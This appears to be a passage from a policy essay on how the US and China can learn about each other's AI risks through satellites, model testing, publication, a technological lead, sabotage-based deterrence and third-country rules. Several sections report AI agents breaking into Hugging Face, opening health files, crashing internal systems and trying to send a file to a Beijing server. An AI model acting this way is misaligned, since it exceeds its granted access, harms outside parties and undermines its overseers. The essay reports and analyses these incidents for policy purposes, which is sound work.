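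National technical means also worked better in the Cold War because each side agreed to make the other's monitoring easier. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were monitoring. Under START, each side cut up retired bombers and left the pieces in the open for the other to photograph. A similar rule for AI could require each country to leave the cooling equipment of its large data centres uncovered, so that the other could estimate the centres' power use from satellite images.

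### Testing the rival's published models

CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, has evaluated several Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check its set-up. It then ran nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the tests in advance, so it could not select those DeepSeek did badly on. The table gives five of the results.

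| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

PortBench and the set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model on them. The model did much worse on these two than on the public science and mathematics tests.

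CAISI combined the results with a statistical method from school exams that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so the American model's odds were about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 would solve it about 7 per cent of the time.

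DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In this case, a government corrected a misleading impression of a rival's capability without asking the rival for anything.

Critics doubt that CAISI is neutral. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap while CAISI shows a widening one. Chinese writers make a similar complaint about other American assessments. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* (2026) published a translation of the think tank's report with a warning that it reflected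 "confrontational" thinking and was meant to build support for suppressing China.

CAISI has an interest in showing an American lead, but its findings do not always favor American models. In an earlier evaluation of three DeepSeek and four American models, it found the DeepSeek models more expensive to use, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

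UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and last updated their assessment in August 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on turning software flaws into attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. That one success matters more to anyone defending a real network than the average scores do, although the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

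Tests are worse at showing why a model behaves as it does. In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, outside researchers thought Alibaba had probably trained the model to save files on its own cloud servers, and they criticised Cohere for steering the model towards the behaviour. The following month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

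Beijing cannot test closed American models as thoroughly, and neither government can test the other's unreleased models this way.

### Publishing without a bargain

Developers can inform a rival government by publishing reports on incidents. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in 2026 even though no comprehensive federal law required it. Chinese officials could read OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack as soon as Americans could. Independent experts could also read it and look for mistakes, which they could not do with a message sent privately.

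Safety research is even better suited to publication. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the United States consider publishing its work on alignment and control (making models pursue the intended goals and keeping them under human authority) even if China publishes nothing in return. Chinese developers could build the techniques into open-weight models, which would make those models safer for Americans too. The think tank limits this advice to safety research because it thinks China has a long record of taking foreign companies' intellectual property.

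The weakness of voluntary publication is that companies choose what to disclose. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to them, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). These figures may overstate the danger, because many of the older models could do little harm and the companies may have run tests privately. But if careful and careless companies both usually publish nothing, an American analyst can learn little from a missing result.

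Incidents are even harder to learn about. Colville, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found descriptions in Chinese laboratories' technical papers of agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems. Colville found no reports in those papers of an agent escaping a properly secured test environment or attacking an outsider. Such incidents may not have happened, or nobody may have published them. China's reporting rules do not require companies to tell the public about incidents.

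Governments can also stop publication. The Chinese developer Z.ai posted a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts think China may change its rules as its open models approach the frontier. If Beijing restricted open weights, CAISI would lose most of what it can test.

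Domestic law can make disclosure more dependable without a treaty. In early September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demanded in a post that the United States subject its own companies to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to trust the auditors.

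### Staying ahead

Many officials in Washington think the best protection against Chinese AI is better American AI. On 8 September, before he proposed incident alerts to China, Bessent told an audience, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

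A lead in AI can make a country safer. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected partners to find and repair flaws in their software. If Chinese developers needed six months to build an equally capable hacking model, American companies would have about that long to fix the flaws Mythos found. These repairs protect a hospital from any attacker, including an escaped American AI agent, and they don't require China to disclose what it is building.

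A country can also use its lead to slow down, but only once. If the United States were six months ahead and both countries normally advanced at the same speed, it could stop for six months before China drew level, or work at half speed for a year. Either way, it would gain six months for safety work and use up its lead. China could give it more time by slowing down too, but the United States would need some way of knowing that China had done so.

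Bessent's argument depends on how China would respond to an American pause. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, an American pause would eventually slow Chinese developers too, because they would have fewer new models to copy. The committee may be exaggerating, but it is hard to argue both that China depends on American models and that it would advance quickly without new ones.

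The lead is also not secure. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls it "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models. Holding a lead like this takes constant work, which leaves less time for caution. Qian found that the lead's defenders could not say how large it would have to be before the country could safely slow down.

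Chris McGuire, the former official who favours tighter export controls, thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. He argued at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. According to VOA, he told the audience that talks could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

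The leading country's own mistakes are the most important risk that a lead in AI leaves unchecked. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and opened Australian health files came from a frontier American AI company.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose that states deter rivals from racing to superintelligence by threatening their AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world with AI, or about to lose control of it, would sabotage the rival's project. It could begin with a covert cyberattack on the training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. Governments that expect this response have little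 reason to race to superintelligence.

This plan requires less goodwill than any treaty. A large data centre is easy to find, hard to defend and slow to replace, so a threat against one could work even between governments that refuse to talk about AI.

But it depends on each government seeing much of the other's progress. Each has to tell a dangerous project apart from ordinary commercial work before the project succeeds. The rival also has to believe that it would be caught. A state that gives up a dangerous project needs others to notice, because otherwise they might attack it anyway.

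Hendrycks and his co-authors consider AI that automates AI research the most worrying warning sign, since progress might then become too fast for rivals to respond. This automation has no obvious starting point. The Center for American Progress notes that one leading laboratory says models are already helping to build their successors. A government could therefore find grounds for an attack now, or it could wait too long.

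In an August 2025 article for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments watching chips and data centres might miss a better algorithm that needed little new hardware, or mistake harmless activity for a breakthrough.

Even a fairly accurate watcher would raise many false alarms if real breakthroughs were rare. Suppose that there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Its opponent's intelligence services sound the alarm in 90 per cent of such years, but also in 5 per cent of the others. The chance that an alarm is real is

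(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

Suppose that an attack causes a loss of 10 units through retaliation and lost trade, and has an even chance of preventing a loss of 100 units if the danger is real. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 20 per cent. A government that reasoned correctly would therefore attack, even though the alarm was probably false. The chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is about 40 per cent. If inspections or an exchange of data cut false alarms from 5 per cent of ordinary years to 1 per cent, the ten-year chance of a false alarm would fall to about 9 per cent, and 65 per cent of alarms would be real.

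Supporters can reply that training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so officials would have far longer to check an alarm than the few minutes a nuclear warning allows. Officials could also start with a limited cyberattack. However, Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sees covert attacks as a problem because a state cannot credibly threaten to retaliate if it may never learn who sabotaged it.

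Covert sabotage would also make ordinary faults look suspicious. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If a rival had announced that it might secretly disrupt such projects, engineers would have to ask whether each unexplained failure was an attack. Deterrence by sabotage therefore gives rivals a new reason to share information, because each would want to prove that it had not broken the other's machines.

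### Rules made by other countries

In September 2026, at the United Nations, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. They want companies to publish safety protocols, with compulsory testing and outside review. They want governments to report serious incidents to one another, and they suggest that the UN consider creating a body to set standards and verify compliance, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

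Smaller countries have some power over AI companies, since they can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to its regulators. European officials could therefore learn things about American and Chinese models that neither rival would tell the other. They must keep companies' secrets, but they could issue a public warning about a dangerous model. They have little power over a model that stays inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

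China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Xi spoke at its launch a year later and called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Dodge and Hochberg see the organization as a way for Beijing to write the rules and slow the United States down. India, which belongs to the American-led Pax Silica group on technology supply chains, has not joined. Washington is unlikely to let such a body inspect American laboratories. Trump told the November summit in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

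Third parties can supply trusted inspectors or a neutral definition of an incident, but they cannot force either rival to grant access. In 1986 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The offer came to nothing because the Reagan administration wanted to continue testing.

### The case against AI arms control

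Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, believe that seeking agreed limits is a mistake. They expect China to sign an agreement and then break it. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not have to. China would also gain from slowing everyone down because it is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

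Dodge and Hochberg's second argument is that inspectors cannot count AI the way they count weapons. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent instead, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them. Claude's authorship does not make the argument wrong, but the factual claims need the same checking as any chatbot's.

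The Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong reason to take the prediction of cheating seriously, but the record is more mixed than that prediction implies. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles while American inspectors checked. Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of secretly developing a missile that the treaty banned. This suggests that inspection mattered more than either side's character.

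The claim that AI cannot be counted is weaker, because Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on counting some of it. A government that wants to deny China advanced chips has to know where the chips go, which Dodge and Hochberg admit is difficult because of smuggling. If officials can track chips well enough to enforce export controls, they can also do so well enough for some kinds of agreement, and if they cannot, denial will not work very well either.

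The Center for American Progress takes a different view of Chinese interests. It argues that talks require only that each side understand the danger to itself, and that the Communist Party should fear an uncontrollable American model because nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The think tank wanted the two governments to use the September talks to agree on an emergency channel, a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on slowing AI development, open publication of alignment research and a joint statement by Trump and Xi. The governments accepted the channel, which suggests that they can agree on some things, though not necessarily on measures that require either to give up much.

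Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA before the November meeting that she did not expect a breakthrough but thought even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later ones. Dodge and Hochberg would probably answer that modest agreements lead to treaties that bind only Americans. But their objections have little force against a warning about an escaped agent, because such a warning sets no limits and the victim can check it against its own logs.

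Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, accept that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. They propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example with special hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to rich markets. The cartel's members would need to agree on the markings and reveal enough to show that they used them, so it would still involve a partial exchange of information.

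### Substitutes and aids

The table sorts the alternatives by what each can do without the rival's cooperation.

| Alternative | What it can do alone | Where it needs the rival | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and espionage | Find large sites and some secrets | Ruling out small sites, and seeing without seeming to attack | Aid |
| Tests of published models | Measure what released open-weight models can do | Unreleased models | Substitute for released models |
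| Publishing | Spread safety techniques and admitted incidents | Incidents that a company or government would rather hide | Substitute for safety research |
| A technological lead | Buy time to repair software and test models | Knowing whether the rival will use a pause to catch up | Partial substitute |
| Threatened sabotage | Make a visible bid for dominance riskier | Telling a real bid from a false alarm | Neither, without good information |
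| Other countries' rules | Govern products sold in their markets | Models kept inside laboratories | Aid |

Countries can manage some important risks without information from their rivals. If criminals use a published Chinese model to attack hospitals, American testers can study the same model and American hospitals can repair their software, whatever Beijing discloses. Negotiators would waste effort bargaining over information that either side can download.

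It holds up better for dangers inside a rival's laboratory. Espionage is the only alternative that could reveal much about those, and a government might learn enough from it to calm its own fears. But the government could not tell the rival what had reassured it without exposing its source, and the rival would still know nothing about the government's own laboratories.
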